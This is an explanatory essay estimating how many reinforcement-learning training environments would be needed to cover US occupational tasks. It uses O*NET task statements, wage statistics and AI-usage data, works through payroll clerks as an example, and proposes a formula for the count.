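# How many training environments would cover the tasks of the economy?

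## The question and the units it is counted in

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by having it attempt a task many times. A grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the behaviour that led to better scores more likely. Developers of large language models turned to this method on a large scale with OpenAI's o1, which trained on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. They have since widened the range of tasks, and office work, such as filing expense reports, making slides from a brief and updating customer records, is now a major area of growth. To practise such work, a model needs a simulated setting, which people in the field call an environment. They call the AI system that acts in it, step by step through software tools, an agent. The technology company Turing, for example, invented a pillow manufacturer named Cirrus Sleep.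 WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*, a radio station's summary of an article in The Atlantic, mentions the firm's fictional financial records, internal emails, workplace disputes and office gossip.

Some developers expect that enough training environments would let AI do most jobs. Estimating that number requires an inventory of human work. The usual choice is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which describes what workers in each occupation do in single-sentence task statements. The estimate also requires an agreed definition of an environment, which the field lacks.

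### How an agent learns from its attempts

Barber and Denain, writing for the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at the startups that sell environments to them. In their account, the model receives a task and a set of actions it may take, such as running code, searching documents or clicking buttons. It attempts the task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm uses the scores to update the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. NVIDIA's *Key Terminology*, a glossary for the company's NeMo Gym training software, divides one attempt into three steps: set up an isolated state, let the model call its tools until it has finished, then score the result. The isolation matters because the model makes many attempts at the same task, and each has to start from the same state.

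The update depends on how the scores of different attempts compare. *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026), a talk by the head of applied research at the training-software company Prime Intellect, describes the algorithm as taking the score, subtracting a baseline, and nudging the weights towards higher scores. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the baseline is the average score of a group of attempts at the same task. Suppose a model tries a task eight times and succeeds twice, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25 (before any rescaling), and the weights move towards the two successful attempts. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing.

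For this reason, several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. An environment that can hold hundreds of tasks therefore stays useful as the model improves, whereas an environment with a single task stops being useful once the model masters that task.

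### Environment, training task and grader

Barber and Denain define an environment as the set of actions open to the model together with the files, applications and data that determine what those actions do. A training task is one instruction with a starting state and a grader. The term "training task" helps distinguish it from O*NET's task statements, which describe what human workers do and have no starting state or score. The grader is the program, model or person that scores an attempt. NVIDIA lists the common automatic graders, which compare the answer with a known one, run tests on the code, check that a file or database has ended up in the right state, or ask a language model to judge. A model that judges usually works from a rubric, a written list of criteria for work that has no single right answer.

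Two examples from the interviews show how much the number of training tasks per environment can vary. The first environment is a clone of Excel. A training task might ask for a pivot table that shows revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. The same clone can support hundreds of other training tasks. The second environment is a code repository, frozen at a moment when some of its tests fail. The training task is to fix the bug, and the grader runs the tests. Environments like this commonly hold just one training task, which Barber and Denain attribute to the relatively low cost of setting up a repository. A working spreadsheet program costs more to build, so its builders have a strong reason to write many tasks for it. The number of training tasks per environment therefore depends at least as much on the cost of building the environment as on the kind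 of work.

### What people count

Barber and Denain warn that the terminology varies. In older reinforcement learning research, an "environment" included the scoring and the range of starting states as well as the rules, and a task was one starting state. Among people who build environments today, some mean a single software container with one training task, and others mean a collection of containers with many tasks. Brown's usage varies within a single talk. He first defines an environment as "a task plus a world", so every new task makes a new environment, and a few minutes later as multiple tasks together with rewards and the software that runs the agent.

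The number of environments in a programming dataset depends on whether one counts tasks or repositories. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, counts each pull request, a change that a programmer proposes to a shared repository, as a self-contained environment. The reported issue serves as the instruction and the accompanying tests as the grader. This gives 807,693 environments from a little over 52,000 repositories, so counting repositories instead would give a number about fifteen times smaller. The gap is wider in an earlier dataset. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) draws 2,438 training tasks from 11 repositories, or about 220 per repository.

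Office work has the same problem. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026), from Tencent, reports 16.7 thousand environments in 40 professional domains and 16,665 tasks, counting the same items as both. Other papers count environments and tasks separately. In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) used language models to write groups of simulated software tools, then wrote about a dozen training tasks for each group. *EnvFactory* (2026) has far fewer environments, with around thirty training tasks in each. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a thousand simulated applications, each with its own database, and OpenEnv's public catalogue, *Environments*, gives the number of training tasks in them as 10,000.

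| Dataset | What it calls one environment | Environments | Training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | a pull request | 807,693 | 807,693 |
| *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* | a folder of work files with one assignment | 16,665 | 16,665 |
| Castellani and colleagues | a group of simulated tools | 6,800 | 79,925 |
| *Agent World Model* | a simulated application | 1,000 | 10,000 |
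| *EnvFactory* | a set of tools with stored state | 85 | 2,575 |

If a company announces 10,000 environments without saying what it counted, it might have 10,000 bug fixes from about 45 repositories, which is SWE-Gym's ratio, or 10,000 applications with 100,000 training tasks, which is Agent World Model's. Nobody can interpret the figure without knowing which. OpenEnv's catalogue has the same problem on a smaller scale. It counts the game Snake as one entry and all of Agent World Model as one entry.

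Chakra Labs' *RL Environments are Worthless* argues that the right unit is the training task. On this view, AI labs buy tasks and the environment is only the means of delivering them, much as a test-preparation book is worth no more than the questions in it. Chakra Labs sells training tasks, so the argument suits its business, but it has some merit, because a perfect copy of a delivery app can't train a model without graded tasks.

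Researchers who study how agents generalise tend to define an environment differently. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) define it as an executable set of rules that fixes which actions exist, how the world responds to them, what the agent observes and what feedback it receives. They define a training task as a goal, constraints, starting conditions and a check for success, all within fixed rules. Two bug reports in one repository, with the same tools, would therefore be two training tasks in one environment. The paper also counts two environments as one if no agent, whatever it tried, could tell them apart from its observations and feedback, even if their code differs. This test works well for finding duplicates, but it helps less in deciding how large a difference should make two environments count as separate, since a single renamed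 command would let an agent tell two otherwise identical programs apart.

In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on growing numbers of environments and distinguished three kinds of variation. The smallest changes only the content, such as a new issue in the same repository. The next changes the structure, such as the tools on offer or the form of the grader's output. The largest adds a new world, meaning a repository, application or website with its own state. They measured error as the negative logarithm of the success rate on held-out tests. The part of this error that more data can remove shrinks in proportion to D^(−α), where D is the number of environments. The fitted exponent α was 0.07 for content, 0.28 for structure and 0.44 for worlds, so doubling D removes about 5%, 18% or 26% of the reducible error. The benefit of "twice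 as many environments" therefore depends heavily on which unit is counted. The models were small by current standards (4 to 14 billion parameters), and He and colleagues stand by the order of the exponents rather than their values. Increasing the number of distinct training tasks, which they tracked separately, gave a gain close to that from new structure, which supports Chakra Labs's view that tasks matter.

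The simulated setting is the more useful unit for comparison with an inventory of work. A setting is an application, a repository or a mock workplace, and it counts as one unit however many training tasks it holds.

### Two limiting answers

If skill does not carry over between tasks at all, so that an agent trained to reconcile invoices is no better at checking expense claims, every task statement needs its own environment. The number of environments is then roughly the number of task statements on the list. Mercor (2025), a company that recruits experts to produce training material, leans toward this view when it argues that people will have to build evaluations and train agents for as long as humans can do tasks that agents cannot. Assuming no carryover is extreme, but the number could be higher still, because one environment may be too few for a task statement that describes work firms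 do in very different ways.

At the other extreme, a few environments would teach skills so general that they carry over to everything else. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, come closest to this. Before GPT-3, developers fine-tuned a language model separately for each job. GPT-3 had trained on a very large and general body of text, and it could pick up a new job from a few examples. Barnett and colleagues, whose company Mechanize builds environments, expect reinforcement learning to make the same jump once developers train across thousands of diverse environments. They estimate the scale from computing budgets rather than from a list of jobs. Their figure is about 10,000 years of work, measured by how long humans would need for the same tasks, compared with roughly six years for the mathematics problems used to train DeepSeek-R1. They propose having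 models rebuild existing software from a specification, but doubt that this would lead to full automation of labour, because a model that codes well may still manage people badly.

*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* disputes a similar bet, which it attributes to the AI labs, that millions of checkable tasks across thousands of environments will produce general problem-solving skill. It argues that training needs a setting that thousands of copies of an agent can replay from the same start. Software repositories allow this, but court cases, election campaigns and new businesses do not, and their results may take months or years to arrive. The essay concludes that whether skill from replayable settings extends to such work is an open empirical question.

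Even the optimists talk about thousands of environments, so the disagreement is about how much work one environment can represent.

### A formula for the count

The pieces of the problem fit into one expression:

N = U × d × c × m / r

N is the number of environments. U is the number of units of work in the inventory at a chosen level of detail, which might be single task statements or O*NET's broader groups of them. Multiplying by d, the share of units that people do on computers, removes work that a software simulation cannot host. Multiplying by c, the share of those units whose results a grader can score, keeps only the work that can be graded. Each remaining unit needs m variants, which are versions of the environment with different software, data or firm rules. Dividing by r, the number of units that one environment covers, accounts for the transfer of skill between units.

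| Term | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| U | occupational surveys and audits of what they omit; wage statistics, for how many units carry most of the pay |
| d | studies that classify work by whether people do it on a computer |
| c | ratings of whether a program or a model can check the outcome |
| m | observation of how much the same work differs between firms, and studies in which language models write the variants |
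| r | training experiments, and mappings of benchmark tasks onto the inventory |

One environment for every task statement means r = 1 and m = 1, with nothing excluded by d or c. If skill is very general, r approaches U × d × c × m and N falls towards one.

The terms depend on one another. A finer inventory raises U, but it also raises r, since an environment that covers one broad activity covers all the narrow ones inside it. The level of detail therefore cancels out if U and r use the same inventory, but the estimate will be wrong if U comes from a fine list and r from an experiment that measured transfer between broad categories. The values of m and r also have to be consistent. If training on one firm's accounting system also teaches the agent to use another's, nobody has to build the second system as a variant, and an estimate that includes it in m but ignores the carry-over in r will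 be too high.

Of the two shares, c varies more with the method used. Brown points out that a report or a customer's refund request has no single correct outcome to check. Much of his talk covers ways around this, such as using panels of language models to judge an attempt afterward and extracting rubrics from their judgments. Someone who accepts such judges as graders will put c much higher than someone who insists on tests. The transfer term, r, is an average over very different cases. A startup founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to produce but carry over less well to other abilities. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that r depends on which environments people build as well as how many.

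N is the number of simulated settings. To get the number of training tasks, a lab would multiply N by the average number of tasks per setting, which ranges from one to several hundred in the examples above.

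## Occupational surveys: how many tasks O*NET lists at each level of detail

The formula for the number of environments begins with U, the number of units of work in an inventory. In O*NET, U ranges from 41 to 18,838 because the database describes the same work at several levels of detail. Its finest entries are sentences about a single occupation, such as "Prepare and file payroll tax returns," while its broadest, such as "Getting Information," apply to almost any job. The choice of level changes U by a factor of more than 400, so it matters how much of the information needed to build environments each level keeps.

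### How the survey works

The US Department of Labor funds O*NET through a grant to North Carolina's commerce department, and the research institute RTI International collects the data. The preferred method is to survey people who do the job. For about 75% of occupations, survey staff draw a random sample from a commercial list of roughly 18 million business sites, favouring sites that probably employ many workers in the occupation. They then sample workers at those sites. Each worker completes one of three general questionnaires, randomly assigned, plus a list of tasks specific to their occupation.

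For the other 25%, staff survey "occupation experts," usually because the occupation is small, new or hard to reach. These are supervisors, trainers and experienced workers, and staff find most of them through professional and trade associations. O*NET's *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018) requires an expert to have at least a year of work in the occupation, five years of experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor, and some experience with the occupation in the past six months. Response rates are falling among employers and workers, and O*NET estimates that experts could supply the data for 40% of occupations by February 2027.

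Workers in the O*NET survey rate each task on an existing list and can write in tasks they think are missing, which O*NET reviews to keep the list up to date. The additions are called emerging tasks, and O*NET added or updated them for 49 occupations in release 31.0, the current one. New tasks also come from outside the survey. For release 29.3, a process that combined AI with subject-matter experts identified drone-related tasks for 55 occupations, according to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*.

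The survey answers give each task statement three ratings. Relevance is the percentage of respondents who say the task is part of their job. Importance is their average score on a scale from 1 to 5. Frequency is how often they do the task, reported as the percentage of respondents in each of several categories. O*NET's *Task Statements* file, which lists the tasks, labels a statement "Core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its importance is at least 3.0, and "Supplemental" otherwise.

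O*NET removes task statements with very low relevance, and it raised the minimum from 10% to 25% in release 29.0, in 2024. The change affected 466 statements in 228 occupations, not counting the 80 occupations that had new ratings in that release. A task that one worker in five performs could therefore be listed before the change and missing afterwards. Workers still do these less common tasks, so a lab that wanted to automate an entire occupation would need to cover some work that the count leaves out.

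O*NET staff survey the occupations in rotation. O*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* shows that they updated between 100 and 126 occupations a year in the 2010s, and between 78 and 101 a year from 2022 to 2025. A full round of the 923 occupations takes more than nine years at 100 a year and almost twelve at 78. Release 31.0 was much larger, with new task ratings for 205 occupations, but many entries still describe work as it was some years ago. The entry for payroll clerks, for example, still includes Netscape Navigator, a web browser that its owner abandoned in 2008.

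### How many entries there are at each level

O*NET has 1,016 occupational titles and collects data on 923 of them. These fall into 22 major groups, such as Office and Administrative Support. Release 31.0 contains 18,838 task statements, or about 20 per occupation. Each statement belongs to only one occupation. If legal secretaries and medical secretaries both schedule appointments, O*NET lists a separate statement for each, so the total counts the work twice.

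O*NET groups its task statements across occupations into work activities at three levels of detail. In release 30.3, O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* lists 2,087 detailed activities and its *GWAs to IWAs* lists 332 intermediate ones. There are 41 general activities. Each detailed activity belongs to one intermediate activity, and each intermediate activity belongs to one general activity.

Task statements don't fit into the tree as neatly, because one statement can involve several detailed activities. O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* lists 24,087 connections between statements and detailed activities in release 31.0, or about 1.3 per statement. In release 30.3, which had 23,850 connections, each detailed activity connected to about 11 statements on average.

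Published totals differ. O*NET's own overview gives "more than 19,000" statements and 325 intermediate activities, which don't match the current files and may be out of date. Researchers also count different sets of tasks. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, started from the whole list of 18,796 statements in 923 occupations, the same total as in O*NET release 29.3. They kept only tasks that people do on computers, which left 2,131 statements in 287 occupations.

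*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) counts 17,951 task statements in 894 occupations in O*NET release 30.0. This count seems to include only statements that have ratings. O*NET's *Task Ratings* for that release covers the same 894 occupations and has 161,559 rows. Each statement has nine rows (one for importance, one for relevance and seven for categories of frequency), which makes exactly 17,951 statements. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink weight tasks by importance when they average them within an occupation, which would explain why they used rated statements.

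Statements can lack ratings because O*NET often adds them before it surveys anyone about them. In release 25.1, for example, it added 62 occupations whose survey data were to follow. Some of the unrated statements are probably recent additions to occupations that already had ratings, because the two totals differ by 845 statements but only 29 occupations. If all 845 belonged to those 29 occupations, they would average about 29 statements each, well above the usual 20. The gap has since narrowed, and in release 31.0 O*NET has ratings for 911 occupations and, by the same arithmetic, 18,420 statements.

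These differences have little effect on an estimate of the number of environments. Using only rated statements lowers U by less than 5%, and moving from release 29.3 to 31.0 raises it by 0.2%. Wang and colleagues' restriction to computer work lowers U by almost 90%, but the formula accounts for that separately, in d.

### Payroll clerks at every level

Payroll and timekeeping clerks are a good test of what each level of detail preserves, because their work looks easy to simulate. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink rank them third of 894 occupations by how feasible it would be to train an AI model on their tasks through reinforcement learning. About 161,000 people in the United States work in the occupation, and O*NET's *Payroll and Timekeeping Clerks* lists 21 task statements, including "Compute wages and deductions, and enter data into computers."

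At a real firm, a clerk doing this takes the hours from a timekeeping system, applies pay rates, overtime rules, tax tables and deductions such as pension contributions, and enters the results in the payroll system. Someone building an environment would need to choose the software, write down the rules and calculate the correct pay for each employee, so that a grader could check the agent's figures.

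The task statement omits the software and the rules. O*NET lists software for payroll clerks, including ADP Workforce Now, QuickBooks, Sage 50, and 25 products for time accounting alone. But the list covers the whole occupation and doesn't show which program a clerk uses for which task, or how the programs exchange data. The tax rules depend on the state, and the overtime rules may depend on the employer or a union contract. It is still fairly clear what counts as correct, because once a builder has picked a set of rules, each employee's pay has one right answer.

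O*NET's entry for the occupation also has 17 detailed activities. Judging by the wording, the statement about wages corresponds to two of them, "Calculate financial data" and "Enter information into databases or software programs." "Calculate financial data" could also describe working out a loan repayment or an insurance premium, which have their own rules, so a builder can't tell from it what the correct answer would be. Splitting the statement also removes the connection between its two halves. A clerk who enters the wrong overtime hours and then calculates perfectly still pays somebody the wrong amount, and an agent has to learn to avoid that kind of error across the whole sequence.

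An intermediate activity covers about six detailed activities on average. Someone building a training environment from the intermediate label alone would first have to choose a kind of work and an industry.

At the top level of the hierarchy, the general activity closest to calculating pay is "Processing Information," which O*NET defines as including compiling, coding, categorizing, calculating, tabulating, auditing and verifying. "Getting Information" is broader still. It includes observing or receiving information from any relevant source, so it covers both a payroll clerk opening a time sheet and a nurse asking a patient about pain. *Payroll and Timekeeping Clerks*, an entry on the state careers site VAView, gives the occupation 81.25 for "Getting Information" and 83 for "Processing Information." These scores are useful for comparing careers but not for building a simulation, because neither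 activity has a particular starting point or a finished product to grade.

Suppose a company built a mock payroll office that could host everything in O*NET's entry. The share of the inventory that it covered would depend almost entirely on the level at which the company counted:

| Level | Total in O*NET | In the payroll entry | Coverage of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major group | 22 | 1 | 4.5% |
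| Occupation | 923 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Task statement | 18,838 | 21 | 0.1% |
| Detailed activity | 2,087 | 17 | 0.8% |
| Intermediate activity | 332 | 17 at most | 5% at most |
| General activity | 41 | 14 | 34% |

The company could truthfully claim that a single simulated office includes a third of O*NET's general work activities. A more generous count could be higher, because workers rate all 41 general activities for their occupation and the payroll entry shows only 14 of them (O*NET, 2023). Three such offices, chosen for variety, might include nearly all 41 activities, but almost all of the economy's work would still be missing.

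### Which level is closest to an environment

The task statement is the most concrete of these units, but statements vary widely in size. For payroll clerks, processing and issuing paychecks is most of a pay run, while distributing and collecting timecards is a small job. Filing payroll tax returns and coordinating charity campaigns that use payroll deductions are also one statement each. The total counts every statement equally, regardless of how often the task is done or its share of pay.

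Statements also overlap in the setting they need. By a rough reading, about 17 of the 21 payroll statements could share one simulated office with a timekeeping system, employee records, bank statements and tax forms. The exceptions are handling timecards, training colleagues, coordinating the charity campaigns and keeping up with changes in the law. Even if skill never carried over from one task to another, one environment could cover about 17 statements, provided that its builder wrote training tasks for each. This weakens the pessimistic case of one environment per task statement, because statements may need separate training tasks without needing separate settings.

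If the same holds elsewhere, the occupation is a natural unit for counting settings, and U is 923. Some startups already build training environments for whole occupations. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink describe virtual workplaces with an email inbox, a Slack account, coding tools and a web browser, where firms can train an AI system to do an entire white-collar job. One payroll office can't represent every employer's software and rules, so the formula has a separate term, m, for variants. Neighbouring occupations may also share a setting, as payroll clerks and bookkeepers often do in small firms, so there could be fewer than 923 distinct settings.

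Detailed activities reduce the count mostly by grouping similar work from different occupations under one label. The 21 payroll statements correspond to 17 detailed activities, so there is little merging within that occupation, but the whole database has about nine statements for every detailed activity. Counting occupations assumes that one setting can hold many kinds of work, while counting detailed activities assumes that skill in one kind of work carries over between settings. For example, an agent that learned to "calculate financial data" in a payroll office could also do it for an insurer.

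Tasks that share an O*NET label can involve very different work. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink give the example of "Draft written correspondence," which is routine and follows templates for a legal secretary but involves high-stakes strategy for a chief executive. For this reason, when they had language models rate how suitable each task was for training, they told the models to take the occupation into account. The figure of 11 statements per detailed activity is therefore better read as an upper limit on duplication than as a measure of it. Comparing the statements by computer, for instance with text embeddings, which represent similar sentences as similar lists of numbers, would have the same problem, because tasks with identical wording would look like identical work.

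The two approaches still give totals of the same order of magnitude, 923 and 2,087. Either is a more reasonable starting value for U than 18,838 for counting settings. Neither total excludes physical work or allows for differences between employers.

Broader groupings can reduce the number to a handful. From their 2,131 computer-based statements, Wang and colleagues identified five skills that the occupations had in common: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They estimate that these skills are involved in 71.9% of the daily tasks of the 287 occupations. They chose 16 test tasks to represent the skills. One of them, checking attendance data, is close to what payroll clerks do when they verify hours worked. It falls under data analysis, along with building a predictive model of stocks.

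Wang and colleagues wanted to compare how people and AI agents do the same work, and a small sample of broad skills suits that purpose. It would be a poor guide to how many environments to build, because training on one task may not improve performance on another task that uses the same broad skill. An agent that can find a missing clock-in record may be unable to do financial modelling, though both count as data analysis.

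## Wage statistics: how pay is spread over tasks

The United States has about 3.5 million general and operations managers, who earn about $473 billion a year in total, and 1,480 agricultural engineers, who earn about $160 million. Each group counts as one occupation. A developer who wants to cover most of the economy's pay can therefore start with the occupations that have the highest total pay and leave many small ones for later. How many can be left depends on how steeply total pay falls from the largest occupation to the smallest.

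### From occupations to tasks

The latest official figures are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which draws on a survey of about 1.1 million workplaces. They cover 155.5 million jobs in about 830 occupations in May 2025. Average pay was $69,770, so total pay was about $10.85 trillion. Getting from there to tasks takes four steps:

1. Multiply each occupation's employment by its mean annual pay. The result is its wage bill.
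2. Divide the wage bill among the occupation's O*NET task statements, using shares that add up to one.
3. Add up the pay of all the statements that belong to the same work activity. If a statement belongs to two activities, split its pay between them.
4. Rank the activities by pay and add them up from the top until the total reaches 50% or 80% of all pay.

No published study seems to have carried these steps through to a curve for task statements. The closest is *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), which estimates what the US pays for programming by multiplying employment, pay, the share of time each task takes and the share of the task that is programming.

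An occupation's wage bill is its employment multiplied by its mean pay, since median pay leaves out the effect of very high earners. For general and operations managers, the median hourly wage is $50.85 and the mean is $64.87, so using the median would understate their wage bill by 22%. Even with mean pay, the calculation overstates the wage bill of occupations with many part-time workers, because the survey counts each part-time worker as one employee and its annual pay for hourly jobs assumes 2,080 hours. The survey also leaves out the self-employed, most of agriculture, overtime pay and many bonuses.

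### Importance is not time

Dividing an occupation's pay among its tasks is harder, because O*NET doesn't record how long a task takes. It has only the ratings for relevance, importance and frequency, and researchers combine them differently. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's set of test assignments from professional work, uses all three. *Working with AI* (2025), a Microsoft study, uses frequency and relevance to estimate how often the US workforce does each intermediate work activity. *Who is using AI to code?* converts frequency into time by giving each frequency level a share of the working week. In its example, the tasks at one level together take 25% of working time, and each task gets a share of that in proportion to its weight.

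An invented payroll clerk shows how much the choice matters. The clerk runs the payroll 52 times a year, at 24 hours a time. Filing tax returns happens four times a year and takes 26 hours each time. Answering employees' questions takes 2.8 hours on each of 260 working days. That makes 2,080 hours. Suppose workers rate the importance of these tasks at 4.4, 4.8 and 3.6 out of 5. Each $100 of the clerk's pay then splits as follows:

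| Task | Equal shares | By importance | By frequency | By hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the payroll | $33 | $34 | $16 | $60 |
| File tax returns | $33 | $38 | $1 | $5 |
| Answer questions | $33 | $28 | $82 | $35 |
| Tasks needed to reach 80% of pay | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Tax returns get the largest share of the clerk's pay if tasks are weighted by importance, employees' questions if they are weighted by frequency, and the payroll run if they are weighted by hours. Importance weights give almost the same result as equal shares. This would happen in most occupations, because O*NET's core tasks all score between 3 and 5 for importance, so no core task can get more than 1.67 times the weight of another. The clerk, however, spends 12 times as many hours on the longest task as on the shortest. Importance weights therefore make pay look more evenly spread than it is, which raises the number of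 tasks a developer seems to need.

The same problem affects a comparison in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026), which studies how well test tasks for AI agents match the labour market. The paper multiplies employment by O*NET's importance scores to estimate the share of employment that belongs to each of the 41 general work activities. "Getting Information" gets 3.1% and "Working with Computers" gets 2.4%. The paper treats these shares as small, but an equal split would give each activity 2.4%. With importance as the weight, hardly any activity could get a large share, however many hours people spend on it.

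Some researchers have tried to estimate hours instead. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) scores occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI, and compares two ways of weighting the tasks. One uses O*NET's core and supplemental labels, and the other uses estimated time. Switching from the labels to time changes the score for payroll clerks only slightly, from 0.875 to 0.900, but moves telemarketers from fourth place to outside the top 25.

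Hours are the best of these weights, but weighting by hours still assumes that every hour of a job earns the same. Auriel, a practitioner who writes about training data, disputes this in *Your Tasks Are Not Grounded in Economic Reality* and advises developers to target the $200-an-hour part of a marketing job over the $15-an-hour part. Wage statistics can't separate the two parts, since an employer pays one salary for the whole job. If the valuable hours are few, ranking tasks by hours puts too much weight on routine work.

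### How concentrated pay is across occupations

The occupation-level curve can be calculated without task weights. The table below gives it for management, business and financial operations, computing and mathematics, and architecture and engineering. These four major groups include much of the desk work that could be done in a simulated office. They account for 19% of US jobs and 33% of pay, spread over 126 listed occupations.

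| Occupations, largest wage bill first | Share of the four groups' pay | Share of all US pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 32% | 10.6% |
| 12 | 52% | 16.9% |
| 20 | 65% | 21.1% |
| 35 | 80% | 26.1% |
| 126 | 100% | 32.6% |

General and operations managers receive the most total pay, followed by software developers, financial managers, accountants and auditors, and computer and information systems managers. The top 12 occupations account for half of the four groups' pay, and the top 35 account for 80%.

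If pay in the other occupations is spread in the same way, about 80 of the 830 would cover half of all US pay and about 230 would cover 80%. These extrapolated counts may be a little high. The same extrapolation predicts that 17 occupations would cover about 23% of US pay, but at least 24.6% goes to these 17: the twelve largest from the four groups, plus registered nurses, home health and personal care aides, retail salespersons, fast food and counter workers, and elementary school teachers. That minimum counts the aides and the salespersons at the average pay of fast food workers, which is the lowest among the ten largest occupations.

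At about 20 task statements per occupation, 80 occupations have roughly 1,600 statements and 230 have about 4,600. Ranking individual tasks by hours would lower both numbers, because a developer could skip the minor tasks in large occupations. Grouping similar tasks under work activities would lower them further, to the extent that skill transfers between the grouped tasks.

Counting settings, as the previous section did with 923 occupations, also gives a shorter list, but partly because of how officials define occupations. General and operations managers come first mainly because the category is so broad. It may include both the manager of a freight depot and the manager of a hotel chain's regional office, who would need different simulations. Three of the 17 largest occupations in the four groups are leftover categories: "Business operations specialists, all other," "Managers, all other"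 and "Computer occupations, all other." They account for 7% of the four groups' pay, and their titles give a builder almost no idea what to simulate. Agricultural engineers, by contrast, have a narrow, well-defined job. One environment per occupation is therefore least realistic for the occupations with the most total pay, so 80 is better read as the minimum number of settings for half of pay than as an estimate of the number.

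### Pay and benchmark effort

Test tasks for agents are spread over occupations very differently from pay. Wang and colleagues assigned the tasks in 43 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to occupational groups. Management received 1.4% of the examples, although a language model classified 88% of its work as digital. In the official figures, management has 7.2% of jobs and 14.9% of pay, so its share of pay is more than ten times its share of examples. Architecture and engineering has 2.6% of pay and 0.7% of the examples.

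Most of the effort goes to computing and mathematics, mainly programming. The study puts this group at 7.6% of US employment, but the official table gives 3.4% of jobs and 5.8% of pay. Programming is heavily overrepresented by any of these figures. One possible cause of the discrepancy is that O*NET sometimes divides one official occupation into several titles, many of them in computing. If a researcher gives each title the full employment of the parent occupation, the same workers are counted more than once.

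Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to developers' preference for convenient work, with clear instructions and results that are easy to check. This suggests that the missing management tasks are harder to build as well as more valuable. The pay curve ranks work only by value, and the formula accounts for this difficulty through c, the gradable share.

### Pay and actual use of AI

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes the most detailed data on which tasks people give to AI. It matches O*NET task statements to samples of conversations from its chat product, Claude.ai, and from its API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic (2026) identified more than 3,000 different tasks on Claude.ai in November 2025. The ten most common made up 24% of conversations there and 32% of API traffic. Correcting errors in software was the most common task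 on both, at 6% on Claude.ai and about 10% on the API.

Claude.ai use has since become less concentrated in a few tasks, but API use has not. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) puts the top ten tasks at 19% of Claude.ai conversations in February and 33% of API traffic. The change on Claude.ai came partly from coding moving to the API, and partly from a fall in coursework and a rise in personal use.

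The full distribution is much steeper. In Anthropic's report of September 2025, the least-used 80% of tasks made up only 12.7% of use on Claude.ai and 10.5% through the API, so the top fifth of tasks had almost 90% of use. In the four occupational groups above, the top fifth of occupations has 70% of pay, though comparing tasks with occupations gives only a rough idea of the gap. Use is actually even more concentrated, because the curve includes only tasks that appeared in the sample. Even 3,000 tasks are about a sixth of O*NET's list, so over the whole list the bottom 80% would have almost no recorded use.

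The distributions of pay and AI use have different long tails because they measure different things. The wage-bill method assigns some pay to every task in a job, even if nobody would give the task to an AI system. Use depends on whether someone has tried AI on the task and whether it worked. Anthropic suggests that some tasks are rare, and that people can be stopped from using AI for others by a single obstacle, such as a step the model can't handle, data inside the firm that it can't reach, or a missing regulatory approval. A task can therefore rank near the top by pay and at the bottom by AI use.

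Anthropic tallies conversations and API records, so a two-minute question counts as much as a long session of analysis. Its coding agent, Claude Code, splits a job into many small API calls, which can count as different tasks. Anthropic also matches conversations to occupational tasks when they aren't paid work. In February 2026, 42% of Claude.ai conversations were personal and 12% were coursework.

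Claude users also differ from the workforce. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that managers made up 23% of survey respondents, compared with 7% of US workers, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes this to managers using Claude for other kinds of work.

Ranking tasks by use mostly picks out work that models already do well enough for people to hand over. Ranking by pay gives more weight to work they don't yet do, where new training would matter most. Usage data could still help estimate the missing hours, because a task's share of use within one profession can be fairly close to its share of working time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* gives data analysis as 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions and an estimated 27.6% of their working time. However, session data don't show how many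 hours researchers spend on tasks they never bring to Claude.

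## Classification studies: how much work is done on computers

Published estimates of d, the share of work that people do on computers, range from 11% to 56% when based on filtering O*NET's task statements. They differ mostly because researchers asked different questions about the same list. Wage statistics can't separate computer work from the other tasks in a job. For example, a nurse's wage covers both updating patient records, in a system that software could reproduce, and changing dressings, which software can't reproduce.

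### Jobs that people could do from home

The best-known classification, from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, measures how much work can be done at home rather than on computers. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) found that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home. Those jobs paid 46% of all wages, assuming that every occupation works the same hours.

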